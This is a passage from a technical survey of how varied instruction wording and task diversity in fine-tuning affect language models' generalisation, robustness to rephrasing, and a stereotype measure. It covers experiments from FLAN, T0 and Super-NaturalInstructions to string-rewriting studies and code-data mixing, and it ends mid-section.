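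Finally, adding templates can add tasks as well as wordings. A template that asks for a question to fit a given answer creates a new task from existing data. When Longpre and colleagues removed such reversals from their mixture, the zero-shot score stayed at 73.8 on familiar tasks but fell from 50.3 to 41.7 on MMLU. The last step in the T0 comparison should therefore count at least partly as task diversity. This doesn't resolve the conflict, because FLAN's ten templates also included reversals and still brought almost no gain.

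Rewording a task probably has a small effect on average scores and a somewhat clearer effect on stability, which FLAN's comparison could not detect. Controlled tests of instruction count, such as those with string rewriting, avoid many of these complications.

### A gender stereotype

Nearly all of these results concern performance, but Webson and colleagues also tested an inherited bias, using WinoBias. Each WinoBias sentence contains a pronoun that refers to one of two people identified by occupation. The correct answer fits a gender stereotype in half of the sentences and goes against one in the other half. The difference in accuracy between the two halves measures how far the stereotype misleads the model. The table gives average accuracy on the harder type of sentence, where grammar alone does not determine the answer.

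| Training | Answer fits the stereotype | Answer goes against it | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One template per dataset | 73.7 | 60.5 | 13.2 |
| All templates for the original tasks | 78.1 | 67.7 | 10.4 |
| Templates that change the task added | 68.0 | 61.9 | 6.0 |
| The same, with 49 datasets | 66.6 | 57.2 | 9.4 |
| The same, with 55 datasets | 63.8 | 55.9 | 7.9 |

The rewordings raised both accuracies, and the gap shrank because accuracy for answers against the stereotype rose more. On the easier type of sentence, the same step cut the gap from 8.0 to 2.9 points and raised accuracy against the stereotype from 69.6% to 82.3%.

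The smallest gap in the table is less impressive because it came from the model getting worse. When the researchers added templates that change the task, accuracy fell by 10.1 points on sentences that fit the stereotype and by 5.8 on those that did not. Adding more datasets did not reduce the gap further. This is one test with six prompts, but it is direct evidence that varied wordings can weaken the influence of a stereotype. They may do so by making the model better at the task, without changing the association it learned in pretraining.

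### Mixing prompt formats

Wang and colleagues also varied which parts of the instruction the prompt contained. They trained 3-billion-parameter models on prompts with only a definition, only two correct examples, or both, then tested each model on all three formats.

| Training prompts | Tested with definition only | Tested with examples only | Tested with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition only | 45.0 | 36.4 | 46.4 |
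| Two examples only | 22.4 | 49.3 | 52.3 |
| Both | 42.1 | 49.0 | 54.3 |

A model trained only on examples did badly when it had to rely on a definition. The model trained on both definitions and examples did well with either one alone, even though its training prompts all had the same layout. The improvement therefore came from richer prompts rather than more varied ones.

Training on one set of wordings may help little with prompts in a different format. On the 119 English test tasks of Super-NaturalInstructions, T0 scored 32.3, barely above the 30.2 of the pretrained model it came from. Wang and colleagues suspect that their style of prompt was too unlike T0's. Their own 11-billion-parameter model scored 62.0, but it had trained on prompts in the same style as the test.

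Longpre and colleagues mixed zero-shot and few-shot prompts in one training set. They had expected a trade-off between zero-shot and few-shot performance, but as little as 5% few-shot prompts markedly improved zero-shot scores, and 10% or more zero-shot prompts improved few-shot scores. The best proportion of few-shot prompts lay anywhere between 10% and 90%, so the exact balance mattered less than including both kinds.

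When they removed the few-shot prompts from the full mixture, the MMLU score fell from 52.4 to 38.7 on few-shot prompts and from 50.3 to 47.3 on zero-shot prompts. But the zero-shot score on BIG-Bench Hard rose slightly, from 26.2 to 27.6. They also varied the position of the instruction, the separators between examples and the layout of answer options. They report that this repeatedly improved results during development, but they ran no dedicated experiment on it.

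### Millions of templates

Researchers no longer have to write templates by hand. Patel, Raffel and Callison-Burch (2026), in *FineInstructions*, made about 18 million of them from questions and requests that people had typed into chatbots, search engines and forums, supplemented by existing instruction datasets. Their method has four main steps:

1. A small language model replaces the specific details in each query with labelled blanks, as in "Compare and contrast" followed by blanks for two entities.
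2. A second model matches the templates to web documents that contain enough information to fill the blanks and answer the question.
3. A third model fills in the template and composes an answer, at least 80% of which must be text taken from the document.
4. A judge model scores each pair from 1 to 5, and only pairs with at least 4 remain.

This produced about 1.08 billion instructions from one large web corpus, based on 4.3 million different templates. Patel and colleagues checked whether a few templates dominated and found that none accounted for more than 0.09% of the instructions. That still allows almost a million uses of a single template, although most templates were used fewer than a thousand times.

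The check also cannot detect habits that many templates share. About half of the instructions come from templates based on GooAQ, a collection of search-engine questions, and another 27% from Reddit questions. If people tend to phrase search queries in similar ways, thousands of separate templates can repeat the same pattern, much as "how long" recurred in MC-TACO questions written by different workers.

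Diminishing returns appear here as well. The number of distinct templates in use, y, grew with the number of documents, x, approximately as

y = 16,891 × x^0.24

Doubling the number of documents therefore adds only about 18% more templates, and ten times as many documents add about 74%.

Researchers made FLAN and T0 by fine-tuning pretrained models. Patel and colleagues instead trained models from scratch on only instruction–answer pairs, and compared them with models trained on the same number of tokens in other forms. The table gives results for models with 1.8 billion parameters trained on about 300 billion tokens. MixEval combines questions from several academic benchmarks, and MixEval-Hard is its harder version.

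| Training data | MixEval | MixEval-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Original web documents | 24.0 | 17.1 |
| Rephrased documents | 22.8 | 18.4 |
| Documents with generated questions and answers | 27.1 | 18.9 |
| Nemotron-CC's mixture of generated data | 24.5 | 16.7 |
| FineInstructions | 33.0 | 21.8 |

On AlpacaEval, which uses typical chatbot requests, a judge model picked the FineInstructions model's answers in 64% to 76% of comparisons with these alternatives. With a different corpus of 23 billion tokens, FineInstructions scored 31.7 on MixEval, compared with 17.8 for the original documents and 19.8 for an earlier method of generating instructions.

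These are large gains, and Patel and colleagues suggest that the diversity of the queries helps explain them. But their data differ from the alternatives in other ways. The questions make sense without the source document, whereas those in the other datasets often do not. The judge model also removes poor answers, and a separate comparison showed that this step improves results by itself. The layout of the data is uniform, with a fixed label before every instruction and a fixed label before every answer, and the test prompts repeat this layout.

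The benchmarks measure answer quality, not reliance on cues or inherited bias. To find out how much the 18 million templates contribute, researchers would have to run the same pipeline with a few hundred templates, keeping the documents, filtering and number of tokens the same.

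## Reworded and misleading instructions as tests of what models learned

A model that follows its instructions should perform about as well when someone rewords them, and much worse when they are wrong or nearly empty. The models that came after FLAN and T0 did not reliably do either. Researchers found this by testing models on wordings not in the training data, and by training others on instructions with most of the content removed.

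### New wordings for familiar kinds of task

Sun, Shaib and Wallace (2023), in *Evaluating the Zero-shot Robustness of Instruction-tuned Language Models*, asked 36 graduate students in language processing to write instructions for 75 tasks from MMLU and a shortened version of BIG-bench. For comparison, they took instructions for the same general types of task from each model's training data, such as "Pick one category for the following text". They tested three model families: Flan-T5, trained on the Flan 2022 mixture; T0++, the T0 version trained on the most datasets; and Alpaca, a LLaMA model fine-tuned on 52,000 instructions written by a language model.

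The scores below are averages over four groups of tasks. One is MMLU, and the other three are BIG-bench tasks where the model answers a question, chooses between two options, or chooses among several categories.

| Model | Wordings seen in training | New wordings | Drop | Largest drop in one group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5, 3 billion parameters | 57.3 | 54.2 | 3.1 | 5.5 (two options) |
| Flan-T5, 11 billion | 61.4 | 59.2 | 2.2 | 3.4 (questions) |
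| T0++, 11 billion | 52.6 | 49.8 | 2.8 | 11.4 (two options) |
| Alpaca, 7 billion | 44.1 | 38.5 | 5.6 | 15.7 (several categories) |
| Alpaca, 13 billion | 49.1 | 43.9 | 5.2 | 14.0 (several categories) |

Scores also varied more across new wordings than across seen ones. For the larger Flan-T5 on BIG-bench questions, the standard deviation across wordings was 1.8 points with seen instructions and 8.5 with new ones. Sun and colleagues repeated the test on Flan-T5 models from 80 million to 11 billion parameters, and the gap between seen and new instructions did not seem to shrink with size. The number of distinct training instructions does not predict robustness by itself either. Alpaca had many more than T0++, yet its scores fell about twice as much, although the two models differ in many other ways.

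On MMLU the drop was at most 2.2 points, and T0++ gained slightly. The students had written one general kind of multiple-choice instruction for all of MMLU, and the models' internal representations of these instructions were close to those of familiar ones. Across individual instructions, however, the link between distance from familiar instructions and loss in accuracy was weak (p = 0.08). Part of the drop on BIG-bench may have a cause other than unfamiliarity, because the seen instructions were general and the students' were written for particular tasks.

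In a follow-up on seven BIG-bench datasets, the 11-billion-parameter Flan-T5 did better on average with a wrong instruction it had seen in training than with a correct one it had not. The wrong instruction came from a completely different task with the same form of answer. The researchers counted whichever permitted answer the model gave the highest probability, so answers in the wrong form could not lower its score, and the familiar wording seems to have helped by itself.

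Ni, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness to Instructions of Large Language Models*, gave six models the same inputs under two tasks. The models had to identify how two names in a sentence were related, either through a multiple-choice question, a format used in their training, or through relation extraction, which was not. F1 was lower for relation extraction in 18 of 24 comparisons. On one dataset, the larger Flan-T5 scored 66.8 on multiple choice and 49.8 on relation extraction. Some of the difference could come from the answer options, because the multiple-choice version wrote each one out as a sentence, while relation extraction used codes such as "per:schools_attended".

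### Stripped definitions and wrong examples

Kung and Peng (2023), in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, altered the training instructions. They fine-tuned T5-large on 756 tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions, whose prompts combine a definition with worked examples, and tested it on 119 new tasks.

Some models got the full definitions, some got none, and some got stripped definitions that listed only the permitted answers. For example, one task gives the beginning and end of a short story and asks which of two middle sentences makes it implausible. Its stripped definition was "Label: 1. Label: 2." For tasks without a fixed set of answers, such as writing a question about a paragraph, the stripped definition was blank. Each model had the same kind of definition in training and testing.

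In a separate experiment, Kung and Peng kept the definitions and trained some models with a worked example whose answer had the right form but was wrong. These models saw correct examples when tested.

Models trained on stripped definitions scored almost as high as those trained on full ones, with 10 to 800 training examples per task. Wrong worked examples also barely lowered scores with up to 50 training examples per task.

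To see why instruction tuning helps, Kung and Peng calculated how well a model would do by picking a permitted answer at random. On tasks with a fixed set of answers, random guessing gets 42.6% right. T5-large got 12.8% right before instruction tuning and 43% after training on one example per task, while the share of its answers that were permitted rose from 27% to 97%. By these figures, about 47% of its permitted answers were correct before training and 44% after, so at this stage the model had learned which answers were allowed but not how to choose among them.

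Kung and Peng infer that much of the models' improvement may come from superficial patterns like this one. The inference is strongest for small amounts of data. It is weaker at 200 training examples per task, where the model got 52% right, clearly more than guessing would, and models trained with correct worked examples began to do slightly better than those trained with wrong ones.

The finding about definitions is also limited, because the stripped prompts still contained two correct worked examples, and a model can often work out the task from those. The experiment shows only that a definition adds little when examples are present. Models did use the examples, since scores fell when the researchers tested them with wrong ones, mostly on analogies such as "soda : can. water : ?". Super-NaturalInstructions has only one definition per task, so a model trained on it can recognise each task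 from the examples and may never need the definition, much as models in a later case ignored a prompt that never varied.

T0's results are further evidence against pure guessing. It scored only 34.0% on tasks with fixed answers, below random guessing, because over a third of its answers were not among the permitted options. When Kung and Peng forced it to choose a permitted option, its score rose to 51.3%, so it had learned something about the tasks but often failed to follow the answer format.

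They also ran the comparison on LLaMA and Alpaca, both with 7 billion parameters. They fine-tuned LLaMA on the tasks with full or stripped definitions. The Alpaca scores below are for the model as released, with the definitions changed only in testing. The first column of scores shows the percentage of exact matches, and the second shows overlap with a reference answer.

| Model | Definitions | Tasks with fixed answers | Other tasks |
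|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, fine-tuned on the tasks | Full | 59.2 | 48.8 |
| LLaMA, fine-tuned on the tasks | Stripped | 56.6 | 45.8 |
| Alpaca, as released | Full | 45.1 | 44.4 |
| Alpaca, as released | Stripped | 41.7 | 34.8 |

LLaMA lost only about three points without full definitions, but both versions did far better than guessing. Alpaca lost almost ten points on open-ended tasks, so the definitions were helping it. This may be because its training instructions were more varied, but a change also hurts a model more when it appears only in testing than when the model has trained with it.

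A real advantage for full definitions can still have a superficial cause. In one task with seven labels, 94% of the correct answers combined the label "REFERENCE" with some text from the input. The full definition included that word eight times and each other label at most once. The model trained on full definitions used the label in 55% of its answers, compared with 4% for the other model, and scored 33.8 points higher on overlap. Neither model got any answer completely right.

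### Does varied wording need its own training objective?

Ordinary supervised fine-tuning on paraphrases rewards the correct answer to each wording separately, without comparing the model's outputs for two wordings of the same request. Several researchers have added a loss term that makes this comparison, because they think varied wordings alone are not enough.

Sun and colleagues had GPT-4 paraphrase about 1,000 training instructions and used the loss

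L = L_CE + λ L_KL

where L_CE is the usual loss on the reference answers. L_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's output probabilities for the original instruction and for a paraphrase. It is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart, and λ sets its weight. The researchers trained only a short series of vectors placed before each prompt and left the rest of the model unchanged.

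This raised Alpaca's BIG-bench score with new wordings from 42.9 to 46.6, and the smaller Flan-T5's from 51.9 to 53.7. On MMLU, Alpaca gained 2.1 points and Flan-T5 gained 0.4. Training the same vectors on the same paraphrases without the extra term gained at most 0.3 points on any of these tests. Training the whole model on the paraphrases without the extra term made it worse, and Flan-T5 fell to 42.3 on BIG-bench. The extra term helped here, but a thousand paraphrased instructions provide only a little diversity in wording.

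Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Instruction Tuning*, worked with more data and compared internal representations instead of outputs. They took 52,000 examples from 25 FLAN datasets and paired each with a copy that used another of FLAN's templates. They then fine-tuned Alpaca to give the two versions similar representations, and to give different ones to examples with the same instruction but a different input and answer. With h for the representation of an example, h⁺ for its reworded copy and h⁻ for each contrasting example, the added loss is

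L = − log [ exp(sim(h, h⁺)/τ) / ( exp(sim(h, h⁺)/τ) + Σ exp(sim(h, h⁻)/τ) ) ]

Here sim is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction, and τ is a constant they set to 0.05. With a single contrasting example, the loss is 0.69 if that example is as similar to the original as the reworded copy is. The loss falls to 0.13 if the copy's similarity is 0.9 and the contrasting example's is 0.8. A small difference in similarity is therefore enough to remove most of the loss.

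Yan and colleagues tested the model on ten datasets of a kind it had seen in training, but with six new instructions for each. They also corrupted or paraphrased these instructions.

| Test instructions | Alpaca before | After ordinary fine-tuning on the pairs | With the contrastive loss added |
|---|---|---|---|
| New wordings | 52.0 | 69.2 | 71.1 |
| With altered characters | 46.3 | 65.6 | 69.4 |
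| With words replaced by similar ones | 45.0 | 63.1 | 67.5 |
| With random strings added | 50.4 | 65.8 | 68.8 |
| Paraphrased | 52.7 | 67.9 | 69.4 |

The reported average gain from the contrastive loss is 2.5 points, although the averages in the table give 2.9. Most of the gain comes from corrupted instructions. For instructions that people had properly reworded, in the first and last rows of the table, the loss adds less than two points. Ordinary fine-tuning gives a much larger improvement, but this doesn't measure the value of varied wording, because Alpaca was also learning the tasks.

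A retest of the contrastive loss on newer models found even less benefit. Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, fine-tuned two Llama 3 and two Qwen3 models (0.6 to 8 billion parameters) on 48 datasets and tested them on 11 datasets from new types of task. Some runs used one template per dataset and others used several. Simply shuffling all the templates together raised the average score by 1.4 to 4.1 points over single-template training and gave the best accuracy on three of the four models. On every measure, some way of training on mixed templates with the ordinary loss matched or beat the contrastive loss. A consistency loss much like that of Sun and colleagues did best on the larger Llama model but worse than a single template on both Qwen models.

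The new tasks do not fully explain the difference from the 2024 result, because neither added loss helped most of the models on new examples of the training tasks either. Sadrieh found that the contrastive loss brought representations of reworded prompts together at the end of the correct answer, which a model doesn't have when it starts to respond, but had little effect at the end of the prompt. This might explain why the loss failed, but moving it to the end of the prompt left accuracy almost unchanged on one small model and lowered it by 4.4 points on the other, so the placement cannot be the whole explanation. The retest also kept the weight that Yan and colleagues had chosen for Alpaca, and a different weight might suit the newer models better.

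Sadrieh trained the two smaller models on one, two, three and then all available templates per dataset (6.3 on average). More templates helped, with diminishing returns, and no method of choosing a single template matched the full set. Even so, the gap between the best and worst wording was still 34% to 57% of the average score, depending on the model.

That gap also understates the problem. If two wordings each get half the questions right, but different halves, their average scores are equal even though every single answer depends on the wording. Sadrieh measured this effect as

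1 − (best-to-worst gap in average scores) / (average best-to-worst gap on a single question)

The result was 54% on average, so comparing only average scores misses more than half of the sensitivity to wording. Mixing templates raised accuracy but did not reliably make the answers to individual questions more stable.

Changing how training combines the wordings did make the two small models more stable. Different wordings of the same example often push a parameter in opposite directions, and ordinary training averages these pushes. Sadrieh instead found the direction with the greater total force for each parameter and averaged only the pushes in that direction. This roughly halved the variation on individual questions for the two small models, but lowered accuracy somewhat for one of them. It had no such advantage for the two larger models, which were trained with a method that updates only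 a small set of added parameters.

### Instructions that go against trained habits

Rewording an instruction leaves the desired answer unchanged. In *Inverse IFEval*, Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025) instead tested clear requests whose desired answers break a habit that fine-tuning data tend to teach. Annotators usually write correct, tidy, well-structured answers, and a model may produce these even when a user asks for something else.

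The benchmark has 1,012 questions, half in English and half in Chinese, and covers eight types of instruction. In one, for example, the model must give ten pieces of fitness advice without using a list or separate paragraphs. In another, it must write three sentences with one, two and three typos. A third type uses multiple-choice questions with no correct option. One such question is how many televisions two workshops make in 20 days if one makes 36 a day and the other makes 40. The answer is 1,520, but the options run from 1,516 to 1,519.

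OpenAI's o3 scored highest in English with 75.7%, and GPT-4.1 scored 50.3%. Models that reason at length before answering generally did better. The table compares two 235-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3 on the English questions.

| Type of instruction | Reasoning version | Version that answers directly |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual formatting | 57.9 | 21.7 |
| Deliberately wrong answers | 58.4 | 21.9 |
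| Deliberate errors in the text | 56.6 | 35.7 |
| Code without comments | 79.7 | 85.4 |
| Questions with no correct option or another flaw | 5.9 | 34.8 |
| All eight types | 54.2 | 40.3 |

The version that answers directly ranked fifth on IFEval, a standard test of instruction following, but fifteenth here, so ordinary tests can miss this weakness. Zhang and colleagues suggest that reasoning lets a model reconsider the preferences it learned in fine-tuning. This explanation fits the first three rows but not the flawed questions, where the reasoning version almost always failed to point out the flaw. The same reversal appears in Chinese and in a smaller pair of Qwen3 models.

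These scores show that models have habits that are hard to override, but they do not show that uniform fine-tuning data caused those habits. Zhang and colleagues chose the eight types by looking at common annotation practices and did not train any models on different data. Reluctance to give wrong answers, for example, could also come from later training that rewards accuracy.

### Sensitivity to phrasing in recent models

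Developers rarely publish the full instruction data of their leading models, so studies of these models can measure sensitivity to phrasing but cannot trace it to a lack of variety in training. *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (Zhan, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) found that phrasing had large effects even for a very simple rule. The researchers asked 13 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, to answer 100 short questions in an exact number of words, and they worded this rule in several ways. The table shows the share of answers with the right length for 11 models, omitting two Gemini models that the researchers analysed separately.

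| Wording of the rule | Answers with the right length |
|---|---|
| Do not fail to answer using exactly N words. | 50.1% |
| Answer using exactly N words. | 49.5% |
| Avoid giving an answer that is not exactly N words. | 46.9% |
| Never use more or fewer than N words. | 40.8% |
| Do not use more or fewer than N words. | 39.0% |
| Avoid using any number of words other than N. | 28.9% |

Negation is not the main cause, since the top row also contains one. Across nine models, a positive rule with the number at the end of the sentence cut compliance from 54.9% to 36.7%, close to the 33.8% for the worst wording in the table. Wording also changed how the models ranked. Claude Opus 4.8 came first with the plain positive rule but fifth with "Use no word count except N". Output was capped at 120 tokens and GPT-5.5's reasoning was turned off, so the differences might be smaller if models had more time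 to count.

On questions with a definite answer, average accuracy is steadier. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 somewhat older models, up to GPT-4.1, on paraphrased factual and maths questions. Average accuracy usually changed by no more than 5 points, but for some models up to 23% of the questions received a different grade. On one set of factual questions, GPT-3.5's accuracy by majority vote over all the wordings was only 2.3 points below its accuracy on the originals, yet the majority grade differed from the original grade for 21.8% of the questions. Gains on some questions had offset losses on others, as in Sadrieh's experiments. Human checkers agreed that the paraphrases were equivalent in 92% to 98% of cases, so a few may have changed the meaning, but too few to explain a change of this size.

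Other tests found almost no sensitivity to prompt changes. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered about 98% to 99% of 1,037 law school admission questions correctly, whether the prompt had no added instructions, an expert persona or a strict format, but scores that high leave little room for variation. That limit does not apply to *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), which posed dilemmas about whether to attend first to a living being or an object. Paraphrasing 262 of these dilemmas produced no statistically reliable shift in four models' choices. However, the paraphrases kept the options in their original order, and the study compared overall rates, which can stay the same while individual answers change.

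## String rewriting: how many different instructions a model needs

When a model fails on a new request in ordinary language, the cause may be the instruction, the material it applies to, or a gap in pretraining. In *Instruction Diversity Drives Generalization To Unseen Tasks*, Zhang, Wang and Charton (2024) separated these causes by training small models from scratch on an artificial task with strings of letters. The models needed several hundred different instructions before they could follow new ones. In three follow-up papers, the same researchers looked for similar effects in pretrained models, where the benefit of variety was smaller and less certain.

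### The task

Each prompt contains a search pattern, a replacement and an input string. The correct answer is the input with the leftmost occurrence of the pattern replaced. If the rule is aa → bac and the input is caaba, the pattern matches the second and third letters, and replacing them gives cbacba. In a harder version of the task, the pattern may be missing from the input, in which case the model must return the input unchanged. For example, the same rule leaves "canada" as it is.

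In string rewriting, the rule is the instruction and the string is the input, so the researchers could change the number of rules and the kind of strings independently. This is hard in ordinary language, where a new task usually involves new material.

The task comes from Markov algorithms, a model of computation in which an ordered list of rules rewrites a string. Each step applies the first rule that fits, at the leftmost place it fits, until no rule fits or a special stop rule applies. For example, the single rule ba → ab sorts the letters of bba by turning it into bab and then abb. Longer lists can carry out any computation, and Zhang and colleagues argue that this makes their simple task quite general.

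The argument has a practical limit, because the trained models performed only one rewrite at a time. *ONLY-IF* (2024), one of the follow-up papers, gives an example that takes 11 rewrites to turn abb into abbbba, which is abb followed by its reverse. A model that got 99% of single rewrites right would complete this example about 90% of the time, but would almost never complete 1,000 rewrites without an error.

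### A threshold at about 400 rules

The models had the architecture of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, with only 6 layers and 256 numbers to represent each token. Inputs had 50 letters and search patterns had 20. Every model trained on one million examples, divided evenly among either a few rules or many. The test set had 100,000 examples with rules that were not in the training data.

Models trained on fewer than 300 rules never succeeded on new ones, even with more than 3,000 examples per rule, while models trained on 1,000 or more always did, even with only a handful of examples of each. Accuracy jumped at around 400 rules, although Zhang and colleagues elsewhere put the threshold for the same experiment at 500. The jump was much more abrupt than the steady gains from extra tasks in FLAN and Super-NaturalInstructions.

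There are about 2 × 10²⁸ possible patterns of 20 letters, so even 1,000 rules cover almost none of them. A model that succeeds on new rules must therefore take the pattern and the replacement from the prompt. With only 200 rules, a model can probably do well in training by memorising each one. Theoretical studies of in-context learning, in which a model infers a task from examples in its prompt, describe similar transitions. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) finds that models change sharply from memorising to generalising as tasks become more diverse, at a point that does not depend on the test tasks. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) proposes a critical diversity above which a model never settles into memorising.

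Because the budget is fixed, adding rules also reduces the number of examples per rule. Zhang and colleagues conclude that too few rules fail regardless of the number of examples, but they tried only one number of examples for each number of rules. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) separated the two effects in a related experiment. As the number of rare tasks grew within a fixed share of the training data, a small transformer switched to a different way of inferring the task. Further runs showed that the cause was the shrinking amount of data per task, not the number of tasks. The switch also depended on the model's width, coming at about 32 tasks in the narrowest model and about 390 in the widest. The threshold of 400 rules may therefore be specific to Zhang and colleagues' model and amount of data.

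Within a fixed budget, adding tasks can also make a model less accurate on the tasks it trains on. *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026) found that raising the number of tasks from 24 to 192 improved results on new tasks for two types of learner, but made one of them less accurate on its training tasks.

The threshold also depends on the inputs. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues controlled how many times the search pattern occurred in each training input, then tested the models on new rules with inputs that contained the pattern between 1 and 20 times.

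| Occurrences of the pattern in training inputs | 200 rules | 500 rules | 1,000 rules | 2,000 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 41% | 71% |
| 10 | 0% | 0% | 71% | 88% |
| 15 | 0% | 0% | 59% | 84% |
| 20 | 0% | 7% | 28% | 73% |
| A mixture of 1, 5, 10, 15 and 20 | 0% | 62% | 94% | 94% |

Models trained on 1,000 rules with varied inputs did better than any model trained on 2,000 rules with uniform inputs. Adding more rules only partly made up for the lack of variety in the inputs.

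### Overcoming a default answer

When some training inputs lacked the pattern, models trained on few rules learned to return every input unchanged, which was correct only for inputs without the pattern. Models trained on more than about 400 rules also made the replacements, and it made little difference whether 10% or 50% of the training examples called for no change.

This is the closest these experiments come to reducing an inherited bias, since always copying is an unwanted habit that the model picks up from its training data. *From Symbolic Tasks to Code Generation* (2024) attributes the habit partly to frequency. A set of 100,000 examples with 100 rules and 10% unchanged inputs has 10,000 examples of copying but only 900 replacements for each rule. The habit disappeared with 1,000 rules, although each rule would then have only 90 replacements and frequency alone should have made the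 habit stronger. The model had probably begun to treat all the replacements as one operation.

### Uneven numbers of examples

Real datasets contain far more examples of some tasks than of others. To imitate this, Zhang and colleagues divided a million examples among the rules according to a power law,

f(x) = α x^(α−1)

where a smaller α concentrates the examples on fewer rules. Models trained on 10,000 or 100,000 rules still succeeded on new rules. With 1,000 rules, accuracy fell steeply once α dropped below 0.2.

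They explain the drop by saying that rules with less than 0.1% of the examples are hardly visible, so the model effectively trains on fewer than 500 rules. This doesn't fit the main experiment, where models trained on 100,000 rules did well with only ten examples of each, far fewer than the 1,000 that make up 0.1%. If x is a rule's rank, scaled from 0 to 1, then at α = 0.2 the rarest 500 of 1,000 rules still average about 260 examples each, while the ten most common take 40% of the data. The drop may have more to do with a few rules dominating the data than with the others being rare.

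### Many rules of one kind

Zhang and colleagues next restricted the patterns and replacements to three kinds of string:

- repeated letters, such as aaabbbccc;
- a repeated block, such as abcabc;
- a block that alternates with its mirror image, such as abccbaabc.

The number of repetitions, k, sets how tight the restriction is. Each pattern had 60 letters, so with k = 3 about the first 20 letters are chosen freely and determine the rest, while with k = 6 only the first 10 are. The models were trained on rules with k of at least 3 and tested on rules with a lower k.

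Models trained on only one kind of rule could follow new rules of the same kind and tightness, but had zero accuracy on looser rules. Combining repeated letters with repeated blocks did not help. Models trained on all three kinds still failed with 500 rules, but with 5,000 they reached high accuracy, including on rules with no restriction. Generalizing to looser rules was harder when the training rules were tighter.

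Using many instructions is therefore not enough if they all share a pattern, like the "how long" questions in MC-TACO. But Zhang and colleagues report only one combination of two kinds. Mirrored strings and just one other kind might have been enough, so the result does not show that three kinds are needed.

### From letters to language

String rewriting differs from ordinary instruction following because every prompt asks for the same operation with different letters. A new rule is like "replace cat with dog" after training on "replace red with blue". In the FLAN experiments, a new task could differ from the training tasks as much as translation differs from summarisation. The threshold therefore shows how many different instructions a model needs before it starts to follow the details of a familiar type of request, but not how many types of request it must be trained on to handle a new type.

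Pretrained models can already replace strings, so Zhang and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B a harder version in which it had to replace a word and encrypt the replacement by shifting its letters. For example, if the rule replaces "cat" with "dog" and the shift is 3, the model must write "grj". They used 40,000 training sentences, 40% of which needed no change, and tested the model on new words. When trained on few rules, the model again handled only the sentences that needed no change, but with more rules it could do the full task. In a set with 9,000 rules, removing half the examples evenly did no harm, but removing them unevenly did.

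Algebra required the models to recognise more abstract patterns. *Diversification Catalyzes Language Models’ Instruction Generalization To Unseen Semantics* (2025) tested whether Mistral-7B could apply rules such as a² − b² = (a + b)(a − b) to longer expressions. The model had to match a to 2x + 5 and b to 3y − 6, for example. With the training set fixed at 50,000 examples, going from 10 to 40 rules raised accuracy on new rules from 44% to 80%. When the expressions inside the pattern were more deeply nested, accuracy rose from 33% to 58%. Variety helped with only 40 rules, so the threshold of 400 from the string experiment does not carry over to pretrained models.

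Based on these experiments, Zhang and colleagues also suggest that diverse instructions might make models less susceptible to biases in their training data. They say this would need much more research. None of their four papers measures a social bias, a cognitive bias or a harmful disposition.

### Code models with some general instructions

Zhang and colleagues tested whether replacing some of the coding tasks in a training set with general instructions produces a better coding model. They fine-tuned two pretrained code models on 20,000 examples, of which up to 5,000 were instructions from the Alpaca dataset and the rest were coding tasks. The table shows the percentage of programming problems solved on the first attempt, averaged over the benchmarks HumanEval and MBPP and stricter versions of both.

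| General instructions among the 20,000 examples | DeepSeek-Coder, 6.7 billion parameters | CodeQwen, 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64.2 | 65.4 |
| 1,000 | 66.2 | 67.2 |
| 2,000 | 67.1 | 68.1 |
| 3,000 | 66.2 | 67.9 |
| 4,000 | 66.0 | 66.0 |
| 5,000 | 64.5 | 66.9 |

Both models did best with 10% general instructions, which added almost three points. At 25%, DeepSeek-Coder lost nearly all of that gain, while CodeQwen kept about half. CodeQwen's score at 4,000 is probably a mistake, because all four benchmark scores behind it are identical to DeepSeek-Coder's.

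The gains are also uneven. With 2,000 general instructions, DeepSeek-Coder improved by 6.1 points on HumanEval (10 of its 164 problems), but its MBPP score fell by 0.3. CodeQwen improved on all four benchmarks, by 1.0 to 3.6 points. The experiment didn't test replacing the same coding tasks with code from another source, so the benefit might come from adding any second dataset, even one limited to coding.

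The best proportion changed with a larger training set of 75,000 examples. The baseline was MagiCoder, an existing model trained only on coding tasks, which scored 66.4. Replacing 1,000 of the tasks with Alpaca instructions raised the score to 68.1, while replacing 15,000 raised it to 67.2. The best mixture, with 1,250 Alpaca instructions and 1,250 reasoning problems, scored 68.4. Using 7,500 of each gave 65.9, the only score below MagiCoder's. But reducing the best mixture to 500 of each also lowered the score, to 66.8, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

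Zhang and colleagues emphasise that the model trained on the mixed set of 20,000 examples beat the one trained on MagiCoder's 75,000 coding tasks. The margin was only 0.7 points, and the two models were also trained differently. The researchers updated all the parameters of the model trained on 75,000 examples, but trained only a small set of added parameters for the model trained on 20,000.

The algebra experiments show a clearer peak. Zhang and colleagues trained Mistral on a set of specialised rules mixed with examples of other rules, then tested the specialised rules on more deeply nested expressions than in training. With 40 other rules, accuracy was 19% when their examples made up 2% of the data, 40% at 10% and 26% at 20%. At a fixed proportion, increasing the number of other rules from 5 to 40 raised accuracy from 7% to 33%, or from 6% to 36% with a larger set of specialised rules.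 Both tests use harder versions of familiar tasks, so practice with unrelated rules can help out of distribution even when the specialised rules stay the same.

### General models with mixed data

To study general-purpose models, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B on UltraInteract, a collection of maths, coding and logic problems, either alone or with some of it replaced by general instructions, keeping the total the same. The table compares UltraInteract alone with sets that include 10,000 examples from OpenOrca, a general dataset in which GPT models wrote answers to FLAN tasks. IFEval tests whether a model's answers meet explicit constraints, and the other benchmarks cover coding, maths, knowledge and reasoning.

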